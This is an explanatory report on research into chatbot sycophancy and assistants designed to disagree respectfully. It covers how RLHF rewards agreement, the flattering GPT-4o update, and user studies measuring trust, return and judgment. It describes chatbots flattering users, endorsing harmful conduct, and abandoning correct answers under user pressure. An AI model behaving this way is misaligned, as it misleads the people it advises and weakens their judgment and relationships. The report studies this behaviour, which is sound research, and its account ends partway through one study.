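# Whether chatbots that respectfully disagree can keep user trust and improve judgment

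## What respectful disagreement means and how its effects are measured

Chatbots built on large language models tend to agree with their users. This tendency is called *sycophancy* when the facts or the merits do not warrant agreement, as when a chatbot endorses a false claim, praises a weak essay, or takes the user's side in a quarrel after hearing only one account. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the everyday example of a chatbot that is likely to say yes both when asked whether films are getting longer and when asked whether they are getting shorter. Researchers and companies have built assistants that disagree more, and have tested whether people still like and trust them and whether their users' judgment improves.

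### Four replies to one quarrel

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about her birthday dinner. She left an old friend off the guest list because the friend had recently argued with another guest. The friend saw the photographs online and has stopped answering messages. The woman thinks she did nothing wrong and asks whether the chatbot agrees.

An affirming assistant replies that it was her birthday and her choice, and that her friend's reaction is not her problem. A neutral assistant says that hosts may choose their guests and that people often mind being left out, then suggests a few ways to restart the conversation without saying who was right. A disputing assistant acknowledges that she wanted a peaceful evening, then tells her that it was unkind to let her friend find out from photographs and that she owes an apology for that part. A questioning assistant asks whether the friend ever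 heard the reason, and what the woman would have wanted to hear in her friend's place.

Most experiments on this subject compare some of these four designs, and most produce them with a system prompt, hidden instructions that govern how the chatbot behaves. *Pushback* is any reply that disputes, questions or declines to endorse what the user has said. *Respectful disagreement* is pushback that addresses the claim and the reasons for it, acknowledges the user's view and avoids contempt. The disputing reply above qualifies because it acknowledges the woman's motive, names the one act it objects to and doesn't criticize her character.

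The designs are harder to separate than they look in the example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta sort replies into seven types on a scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Neutral replies are hard to classify because, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and gets back a list of suggestions may fairly conclude that the chatbot accepts X. Their automatic labels agreed well with human annotators on whether a reply was affirming, but not on whether it was implicitly endorsing or neutral, so their main figures count only explicit replies.

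A chatbot can also be wrong to disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues class a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback, a fault separate from sycophancy. If the woman had warned her friend weeks before the dinner, the assistant that disagreed with her would be wrong, however polite it was. The aim is therefore *calibrated* pushback, which means disagreeing when the user is probably wrong but not when the user is probably right.

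### Why chatbots lean towards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message, and a second model, called the reward model or preference model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that this model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the training will reward agreement.

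The AI company Anthropic made this argument early, with data, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a human preference dataset, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which reply people preferred. The model was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The paper's claim was moderate. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies harder against a preference model, some forms of sycophancy rose while others fell.

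Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the training should make things worse. Take a message in which the user holds a false belief. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot agrees before this stage of training, and let *β* measure how hard the training pushes towards high reward. For a light push, the probability of agreement changes by approximately

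*β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of correcting replies).

With *p* at 0.3, *β* at 0.5 and agreeing replies ahead by 0.4 points of reward, agreement rises by about four percentage points. Only the reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls, but the size of the change also depends on *p*(1 − *p*). If a model almost always corrects the false belief before training, it has few agreeing replies for training to amplify. When training pushes harder toward high reward, the average rewards no longer determine the direction of the change, because a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh a good average for the corrections.

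Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three collections of real preference data and found a smaller preference for agreement than the simple story implies. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma's group had also used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and only 1.5 points in a collection that sampled annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. It was often largest where agreement was warranted, for instance on factual claims that were true. The collections differed on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, a category close to the birthday quarrel. On these, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly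 disfavoured it. The preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

A failed update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model fits the same account. The April 2025 update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it believed had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company had made several changes at once, so its early assessment does not isolate the clicks as the cause.

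### Two proposals for a less agreeable assistant

The idea of deliberately building the opposite has two much-discussed sources, both from 2024. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, starts with a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot reported a "general consensus" that he was a complex and contradictory figure. Fact-checking would not have helped, because nothing in the answer was exactly false. The professor teaches her students to ask who constructed an account, from which sources, and which other accounts exist. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to act as a *provocateur* that finds the weak points in an argument, offers counter-arguments and asks whether the task is worth doing at all. His evidence comes from classrooms, where software that periodically put critical questions to students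 improved their reading comprehension, and tools that map arguments helped them write better-argued essays. He concedes that such results may not carry over to professional work, and that a "constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users". He leaves open how many provocations to offer, and when.

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, go much further and consider systems designed to be disagreeable, rude, interrupting or hostile. They think such systems might help some people build resilience or question their own assumptions. They prompted existing models to behave this way, then ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 participants invented products, including one that gives brutally honest feedback at work and one that lets young LGBTQ+ people rehearse coming out to a hostile listener. One author still brainstorms with "Debbie Downer", a prompt that makes a model harshly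 criticise any idea. In another experiment, a model called quitting smoking a stupid idea.

Cai and colleagues distinguish *argumentative* antagonism, which opposes the user's beliefs and ideas, from *personal* antagonism, which attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. This distinction defines "respectful" fairly well. An assistant that opposes every idea a person has can still be respectful, but not if it insults them, even when its criticism is correct. Cai and colleagues ask for consent, attention to context and clear framing before any antagonism, and hold that someone who agrees to harsh criticism of their ideas has not agreed to attacks on their identity. They did not test whether anyone benefits. When they asked GPT-4 to attack their draft, its criticisms included the lack of evidence for the benefits, and they amended the paper in response.

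### What the experiments measure

"Does it work?" covers at least seven outcomes, and an assistant can do well on some and badly on others.

Liking and satisfaction are the simplest measures, with people rating the assistant or the quality of its replies on a five- or seven-point scale after the conversation. Trust is the user's reported belief that the assistant is reliable, though what it covers varies by questionnaire. Cheng and colleagues use a scale that separates *performance trust* (whether the model is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) from *moral trust* (whether it is truthful, considerate and genuine). A user could well think a blunt assistant competent but inconsiderate. Reuse intention is a stated wish to use the assistant again, which Cheng and colleagues measured by asking how likely people were to use the model for similar questions in future.

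People who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so, which makes observed return a better measure than stated intention. Academic experiments seldom capture it, because they usually last one session and pay people to attend. Companies can track it among their own users. OpenAI, for example, gives candidate models to a small share of users and compares their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The flattering GPT-4o update also did well in these tests, and the company launched it because of those results, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Return shows whether people want an assistant but doesn't measure whether it does them good.

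The remaining outcomes are changes in the user's opinion and in their confidence in it, which experimenters measure by asking about both before and after the conversation. The two do not always change together, and their causes may differ from those of enjoyment. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots. They found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made the chat more enjoyable. If this holds more widely, a designer might keep some of the pleasant manner and drop the slanted evidence.

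Changing a user's mind does not necessarily improve their judgment. If a user believes ten claims, five of them true, and a chatbot persuades them to reject all ten, they have changed ten opinions and are still right about five. Disagreement should improve *discernment*, the ability to tell true from false or sound from unsound. An experiment can measure this only if it includes items of both kinds and has an answer key, which many experiments lack. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people discuss whether governments should ban single-use plastics and whether a four-day working week should become standard. They warn that a change of opinion on such questions does not necessarily bring someone closer to a correct view. Lower confidence is also ambiguous, because it is an improvement for someone who was too sure of a mistake but a loss for someone who was right.

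Improved judgment is even harder to measure in personal conflicts. For written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues took their answer key from votes on the discussion site Reddit about who was in the wrong. No such verdict existed for the conflicts participants brought from their own lives. A participant who ends up feeling less in the right may have come to understand the other side, or may have yielded to a chatbot that would have blamed anyone.

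### Compared with what?

The measured effect of a chatbot's disagreement depends on which chatbot it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that users rate a flattering assistant 5.5 out of 7, a default one (the model with no added instruction) 5.4, a neutral one 5.0 and a disagreeing one 4.9. An experiment could correctly report that disagreement lowers ratings by 0.6 points compared with the flattering assistant, 0.5 compared with the default one or 0.1 compared with the neutral one.

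A company deciding what to ship would naturally use its default assistant as the baseline for comparison, but the default is a poor substitute for a neutral one. Naveed and Fain found that their default model matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of survey questions with two possible answers. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. The same model agreed 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first, and 89.5% when instructed to flatter heavily. Defaults also differ by model and subject. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the unprompted chatbot in experiments by Rathje and colleagues did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to behave like the flattering one.

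In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the "non-sycophantic" assistant had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. The experiment therefore compared an assistant that always approves of the user's actions with one that always condemns them. It shows that people respond differently to the two, but not how much of the difference comes from liking approval and how much from disliking condemnation. Prompts also usually change more than whether the assistant agrees. Naveed and Fain concede that theirs changed warmth and tone too, so low ratings might reflect either the disagreement or its delivery.

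A few statistical terms recur in all these studies. *Random assignment* means that chance decides which assistant each participant gets, so on average the groups differ only in the assistant. *Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. If a study measures seven independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, a chatbot with no effect has about a 30% chance of appearing to affect at least one. A filed plan stops researchers from presenting that outcome as the one they set out to test. *Cohen's d* measures effect size as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A two-group trial needs about 800 participants in total for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

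A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. When Naveed and Fain compared emails revised with the accuracy-first assistant and with the default one, the difference in quality was 0.027 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from −0.126 to 0.179. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, but they are hard to reconcile with a large difference in either direction. Reporting the result only as "not significant" would have left out that second point.

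## Chatbots that dispute the user's side in personal advice

Cheng and colleagues built their experiments around quarrels much like the one over the birthday dinner. To measure how often existing chatbots take the user's side, they first gathered 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only posts whose writers the community had voted to be in the wrong. Among replies that clearly took a side, 11 widely used models approved of the writer's conduct in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, they approved 47% of the time. The team then tested how such approval affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, published in *Science* in March 2026.

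### Approval against disapproval

Two of the experiments used written scenarios. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit verdict that they were wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it for eight turns with a live chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

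Some press coverage made the disagreement sound milder than it was. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) says the second chatbot told people they might be wrong, which suggests that it weighed each case. In the live chats, it was instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable before the user had described it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* calls the non-sycophantic replies in the scenarios "still polite", which may well be accurate about their manner. The disapproval in those scenarios at least matched an outside verdict, but nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, so the chatbot probably reprimanded some participants who did not deserve it.

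The table gives the estimated difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. A plus sign means the approval group scored higher.

| Outcome | Scenarios, tone varied (804 people) | Scenarios, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
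| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the chatbot lower on every measure when it disapproved of their conduct, though in the live chats its disapproval changed their view of themselves more than their view of the chatbot. The approved group felt 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends, while both kinds of trust differed by less than half a point. The approved group was also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. That percentage implies averages of roughly 4.7 out of 7 for people whose conduct the chatbot had condemned and about 5.3 for the others, so most of the condemned group had not ruled out using it again.

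The effects on judgment were about half as large in the live chats as in the first scenario experiment, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and probably arrive with firmer opinions. The messages people wrote are the closest measure of behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of messages from people who had received disapproving replies contained an apology or admission of fault, against 50% from people who had received approving ones. The approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This suggests that an approving chatbot affects judgment by leaving the other person out of the conversation, and the user doesn't bring them back in.

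One scenario experiment varied the reply's tone as well as its verdict. Half the participants read a warm, informal, human-like version and half read a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The approving reply's lead in moral trust was an estimated 0.57 points smaller when the tone was warm, although the confidence interval just reaches zero.

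The other scenario experiment told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People rated the supposedly human adviser higher on every measure, especially moral trust, which the human label raised by 1.09 points and approval by only 0.68. Yet the replies influenced people's judgment equally under either label. Scepticism about AI may therefore not protect users, since people in this experiment could trust an adviser less and still be just as influenced by it.

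Participants also often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by its verdict. A chatbot that agrees with its user can therefore gain the credibility that one would expect disagreement to earn, at least when the user has nothing to compare it with.

### Validating, challenging and default chatbots

Cheng and colleagues set the approving chatbot in their live experiment to endorse users about as often as leading commercial systems do, but they did not include an uninstructed chatbot. Hall and Hart did, in a study that *Computers in Human Behavior* put online in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes the study in a Korean essay, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a romantic or relationship problem that was troubling them and discussed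 it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default state.

People who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart took these as signs of cognitive engagement, the effort a person puts into reasoning about a problem and explaining it. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

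The experiment measured learning by whether people felt they had learned. Someone whose chatbot disputes their account of a break-up may write a longer reply because they are thinking harder, or because they are defending themselves. Lee points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and that it covered one conversation on one kind of problem. The default and validating chatbots appeared alike, but Lee gives no effect sizes, and the experiment could have missed small differences between them. If the three groups were equal, each had about 146 people, and a comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about a third of a standard deviation or more.

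If default assistants are roughly like validating chatbots, a company that made its assistant challenge users would give up the ratings that validation earns. Lee argues that the technical side is the easy part. He cites a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which de la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its draft raised the reduction to 77%. No real users took part, so the simulation did not test whether people would keep using the changed chatbots.

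Hall and Hart did not include a neutral chatbot, so their experiment cannot show whether a chatbot has to dispute people's views to avoid the effects of validation or only has to stop endorsing them.

### Three chatbots from one model

An experiment testing that idea needs a neutral assistant as well as an approving and a disputing one. Cheng and colleagues had left the neutral assistant out because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) put more effort into making one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their five preregistered studies involved 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations, and every chatbot ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style.

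The sycophantic chatbot had a system prompt telling it to agree with the user's views and support them. For the neutral chatbot, a model first wrote a reply under a prompt that said nothing about taking sides. Models lean towards agreement even then, so a second call to a model removed any validating or affirming language before the user saw the reply. The final reply was meant to be impartial and present several perspectives.

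For the challenging chatbot, the researchers used the neutral prompt and added a hidden exchange at the start of the conversation. In this exchange, a message written as if by the participant asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning, so the model treated criticism as something the user had requested. The chatbot questioned people's views and offered counter-arguments. It was closer to respectful disagreement than the live chatbot in the *Science* experiment, because it criticized the user's reasoning and had no instruction to call their conduct immoral. It still looked for faults whether or not the user had made a mistake.

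The researchers checked the three chatbots before the studies began, had a language model grade a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how much validation and challenge they had received. The chatbots behaved as intended on all three checks.

The first of the five studies asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted far more emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64), from people than from AI. They valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one did better on emotional support (*d* = 0.54), esteem support (*d* = 0.73) and sense of certainty (*d* = 0.39),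 but not on information (*d* = 0.07, not significant). Agreement thus mostly provided the support people preferred to get from those close to them, with no measurable improvement in the advice and new perspectives they wanted about equally from AI.

### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study ran for three weeks and analysed data from 1,364 people, whom the researchers selected to match the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end. The chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each seven to twenty turns long. Participants chose their subject from 16 prompts about someone doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these situations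 because careless approval might do harm in them. This gave the challenging chatbot a fair test, since pushback was often likely to be warranted.

People in the sycophantic group consistently felt better understood by their chatbot than people in the neutral or challenging groups. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. These gaps did not close with use. Feeling understood was the only session measure that rose over the three weeks. The increases were small for both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but steeper for the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise cannot have come from the chatbots learning more about users. Measures such as mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. Lee suggests that a challenging chatbot might earn trust over longer use, but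 there was no sign of this over the three weeks.

The stronger intention to act deserves more attention than the pleasure, because the advice itself differed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less prosocial than advice from the other two. Some people do act on chatbots' personal advice. Lee reports a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 (44.1%) had used it for mental health or counselling, and about 80 of those 449 (17.8%) said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not record whether the chatbot had agreed with what they already wanted to do.

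The results for certainty differed from those for enjoyment. People in the sycophantic group felt more certain of their perspectives than people in the challenging group, but not significantly more than people in the neutral group. This does not establish that challenge lowers certainty below the neutral level, because the neutral group's average could be only slightly above the challenging group's and still be too close to the sycophantic group's for the trial to detect a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues planned their pairwise comparisons against the sycophantic chatbot because they wanted to isolate the effect of affirmation. Their main results do not directly compare the challenging and neutral groups on any outcome, including certainty and helpfulness. The trial therefore shows how a sycophantic chatbot improves people's experience, but leaves open what an assistant loses by moving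 from neutrality to open disagreement.

The sycophantic and neutral groups in the trial did not differ in certainty. This fits the earlier result from political chats in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, where one-sided facts raised certainty and validation mainly raised enjoyment. It is harder to reconcile with the second study, in which the sycophantic chatbot scored higher on certainty after one conversation. However, participants in that study rated how well the chatbot had provided confidence and clarity about next steps, while those in the trial rated how sure they were of their own perspective. People can credit a chatbot with making the next step clear without becoming surer that they are right.

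Affirmation did not make people less humble in the trial either. At the end, the sycophantic and neutral groups were almost identical in intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to admit that one's beliefs may be mistaken (*d* = 0.01). The sycophantic group did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, and their tendency to rate themselves above the people in their own lives was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.11). The sycophantic chatbot's effect on emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of the other two chatbots, although people felt better straight after talking to it.

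The lasting effects were on how participants related to other people. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned chatbot and to friends and family. The sycophantic group's preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group also ended with lower satisfaction in their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Both effects were small by convention, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards seeking its advice. This estimate relies on correlations between measures taken during the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly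 assigned groups.

A further preregistered study by the same team, with 1,099 people, compared the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one after a single conversation about an interpersonal conflict. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or make them less willing to consider that person's perspective. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues had found large effects on closely related judgments, but they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that condemned the user. The two findings could both hold if most of the difference in *Science* came from the condemning chatbot making people less self-righteous, while the sycophantic one left them about as self-righteous as a neutral conversation would.

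Other explanations are possible. Blaming the other person and feeling in the right are different measures, and participants may have taken some neutral replies as mild approval, even after the second model had edited them. But if the first reading is correct, the *Science* results are stronger evidence that pushback changes people than that flattery corrupts them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an assistant that disagrees.

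### Which chatbot people would keep

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 participants each described a personal situation and discussed it with all three chatbots, for three turns each. The chatbots were labeled A, B and C and appeared in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order of the chatbots nor the topic made a significant difference.

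The other 227 people split between the challenging and neutral chatbots. The reported chi-squared value of 103.35 for the three-way split fits only if 125 people chose one and 102 chose the other. The challenging chatbot was therefore the first choice of either 25% or about 20% of all participants. So at least one in five wanted to go on with the chatbot that argued with them, even though they had described a personal problem and might have hoped for sympathy.

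People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than either of the other groups to give as a reason that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. The share who cited the most useful advice did not differ significantly between the three groups. In the *Science* experiments, participants who met only one chatbot called approving chatbots "objective" because they took agreement for fairness. Here, people who could compare the styles were more likely to credit the challenging chatbot with objectivity, but most of them still wanted to continue with another.

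Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to reduce sycophancy much, and that developers will have to change the models. Lee wants users to be able to set the level of disagreement, and he wants companies to make restrained agreement the default in counselling and in conversations where a decision is at stake. He does not expect the market to correct the current agreeable default, because people's preferences helped to create it. But he concedes that someone who needs comfort after a hard day may find immediate contradiction accurate but cruel. So the 54.6% were not all making a mistake, and the study did not ask what each person wanted from the conversation.

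A different study design might produce a different result. Three turns are enough to notice that a chatbot is pleasant but hardly enough to judge whether its objections were good. Nobody told participants how the three chatbots differed, so they could not deliberately choose a critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether telling people about a chatbot's style, or warning them about its effects, would change their choice. The choice was also hypothetical, because participants named the chatbot they would like to keep but the researchers did not observe whether they returned to it.

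### Why dropout says little about abandonment

The three-week trial did require people to come back eleven times after the first session. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of people dropped out before completing all twelve sessions, with no significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.36). Taken at face value, people were no more likely to leave a chatbot that challenged them than one that flattered them.

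But the participants were paid to stay. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies, at a median rate of 12 dollars an hour across the five studies. People in the trial could also earn a 10-dollar bonus, spread over the three weeks, for completing every session. Someone at home who finds a chatbot tiresome can close it and open another. In the trial, closing it meant losing the pay, and no other chatbot was available, so participants who disliked the sessions still had a good reason to finish. The dropout figures therefore show whether people found the sessions worth the money, which is a much lower bar than whether they would choose to have them unpaid.

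Much of the dropout may also have been unrelated to the chatbots. In the control group, which had no conversations and only two surveys to complete, 10% failed to finish. Some people in the other groups will likewise have dropped out because of illness, holidays or a lack of time, which makes it harder to see any difference the chatbots made.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest difference in dropout. If the researchers divided their 1,400 recruits equally, each group had about 350 people, and roughly 55 in each chatbot group left. With these numbers, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a dropout gap of about eight percentage points. The researchers would probably have missed a chatbot that drove away an extra four people in every hundred, though that loss would matter a good deal to a company with millions of users.

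Neither the completion rate nor the weaker ratings establish whether people would leave a chatbot that challenges them. On average, participants enjoyed and valued the sycophantic chatbot more at each session, but whether they would switch products because of that preference depends on factors the trial could not vary, such as habit, price and what else the product does well. Unpaid users of real products are a better test because they can leave whenever they like.

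### Better judgment or lower certainty

These experiments mostly measured how people felt about themselves or the chatbot. Hall and Hart recorded attraction to the chatbot, enjoyment, a sense of learning, and the length and depth of people's replies. The three-week trial recorded certainty and intellectual humility, and found a difference in certainty only between the challenging and sycophantic groups. These measures can't show that anyone's judgment improved, because nobody knew which participants had been right to begin with.

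The scenario experiments in *Science* come closest to testing whether disagreement improves judgment, because the Reddit verdict gives an outside standard. In all four scenarios, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so participants who felt less in the right after reading the disapproving reply had moved towards that verdict. By this standard, honest disapproval improved people's judgment of the scenario they were given by a good margin. The verdict comes from the users of one forum, with their own norms, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results in their survey of chatbots when they used paid raters' judgments instead.

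Disagreement from a chatbot did not necessarily improve readers' discernment. Nobody in the scenarios had behaved well, so a reader who believed whatever the chatbot wrote would have looked as wise as one who weighed its reasons, and a chatbot that blamed everybody would have scored perfectly. The three-week trial has a similar limitation, because its prompts all describe conduct of questionable wisdom. Reddit voters clear many of the people who ask them for a verdict, so a fairer test could mix existing cases in which the person was right with cases in which they were wrong. It could count how often a disagreeing chatbot talks people out of a mistake and how often it talks them out of a sound position.

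## An assistant told to put accuracy before agreement

The disagreeing chatbots in the personal-advice experiments looked for fault whether or not the user had done anything wrong. Naveed and Fain, at Duke University, instead instructed an assistant to weigh each claim on its merits and object only where it found a problem. They ran it through standard tests of accuracy and sycophancy, then had 398 people use either this assistant or one of three more agreeable versions.

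### Four sets of instructions

All four versions ran on GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their system prompts. Naveed and Fain instructed the version they call *objective* to push back directly on errors and poor reasoning, point out flawed assumptions without being asked, and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. Repeating a claim more forcefully did not count as a reason. The assistant was also told to admit uncertainty, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. The prompt included the line "Be direct and respectful, not combative." Naveed and Fain write that they did not intend the assistant to be contrarian, and that the name describes their aim, since the assistant could still be wrong.

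The *soft-sycophantic* version was told to open with agreement, look for the strongest reasons the user might be right, and raise any concern gently afterwards. The *hard-sycophantic* version was told to agree even when it had doubts, never contradict the user directly, and put affirmation above factual accuracy. Both were told to move towards the user's view if the user objected. The fourth version was the default assistant, with no added prompt.

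The objective assistant is meant to offer something close to calibrated pushback. It also meets most of the definition of respectful disagreement, because its prompt directs criticism at claims and reasoning and rules out hostility. But its prompt has no instruction to acknowledge the user's view before disputing it. The soft-sycophantic prompt has one, but it also calls for a good deal of unearned agreement.

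### Firmness under pressure

In the main accuracy test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. In a second test, each assistant answered 12,032 exam-style questions with no user opinion attached. Other tests used personal problems and quarrels, including 1,591 disputes that the researchers presented twice, once from each party's side.

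| Result (%) | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated pressure from the user | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Cleared both parties to the same quarrel | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |

The four assistants had about the same general knowledge, so the instructions mainly changed whether they kept to an answer under pressure. The hard-sycophantic assistant usually gave in within the first two turns. The default assistant was 22 points less accurate under pressure than the objective one, which suggests that an unmodified model already gives in fairly easily.

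The simulated user in the pressure test was never meant to correct a mistake, so standing firm was nearly always the better response, and a model that never changed its mind would have scored well. Calibration also requires giving way when the user is right. Naveed and Fain included that requirement in the objective prompt, but the test did not check whether models met it.

Users' hints also influenced the objective assistant. In another test, the assistants gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, both with and without a remark from the user about the work. When the user claimed to like the work, GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the objective assistant's feedback more positive with the remark than without it in 65.2% of the cases where it saw a difference, compared with 94.7% for the default assistant. An assistant that ignored the remark would score about 50%. When the user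 claimed to dislike the work, the objective assistant's feedback became harsher in about 93% of cases. An assistant that becomes more critical because its user is critical is still agreeing with the user, though this could easily pass for rigour. An instruction to skip unnecessary praise may do little to prevent it.

### Lower ratings for the firmer assistant

In the first of the two user studies, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one randomly assigned assistant. The proposals were stronger content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. After each conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied overall.

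People rated the objective assistant below the default one by 0.78 points for respect (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 for satisfaction (0.39 to 0.90) and 0.52 for trust (0.25 to 0.78), after adjustment for the topic and for each person's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity. It also scored below both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction.

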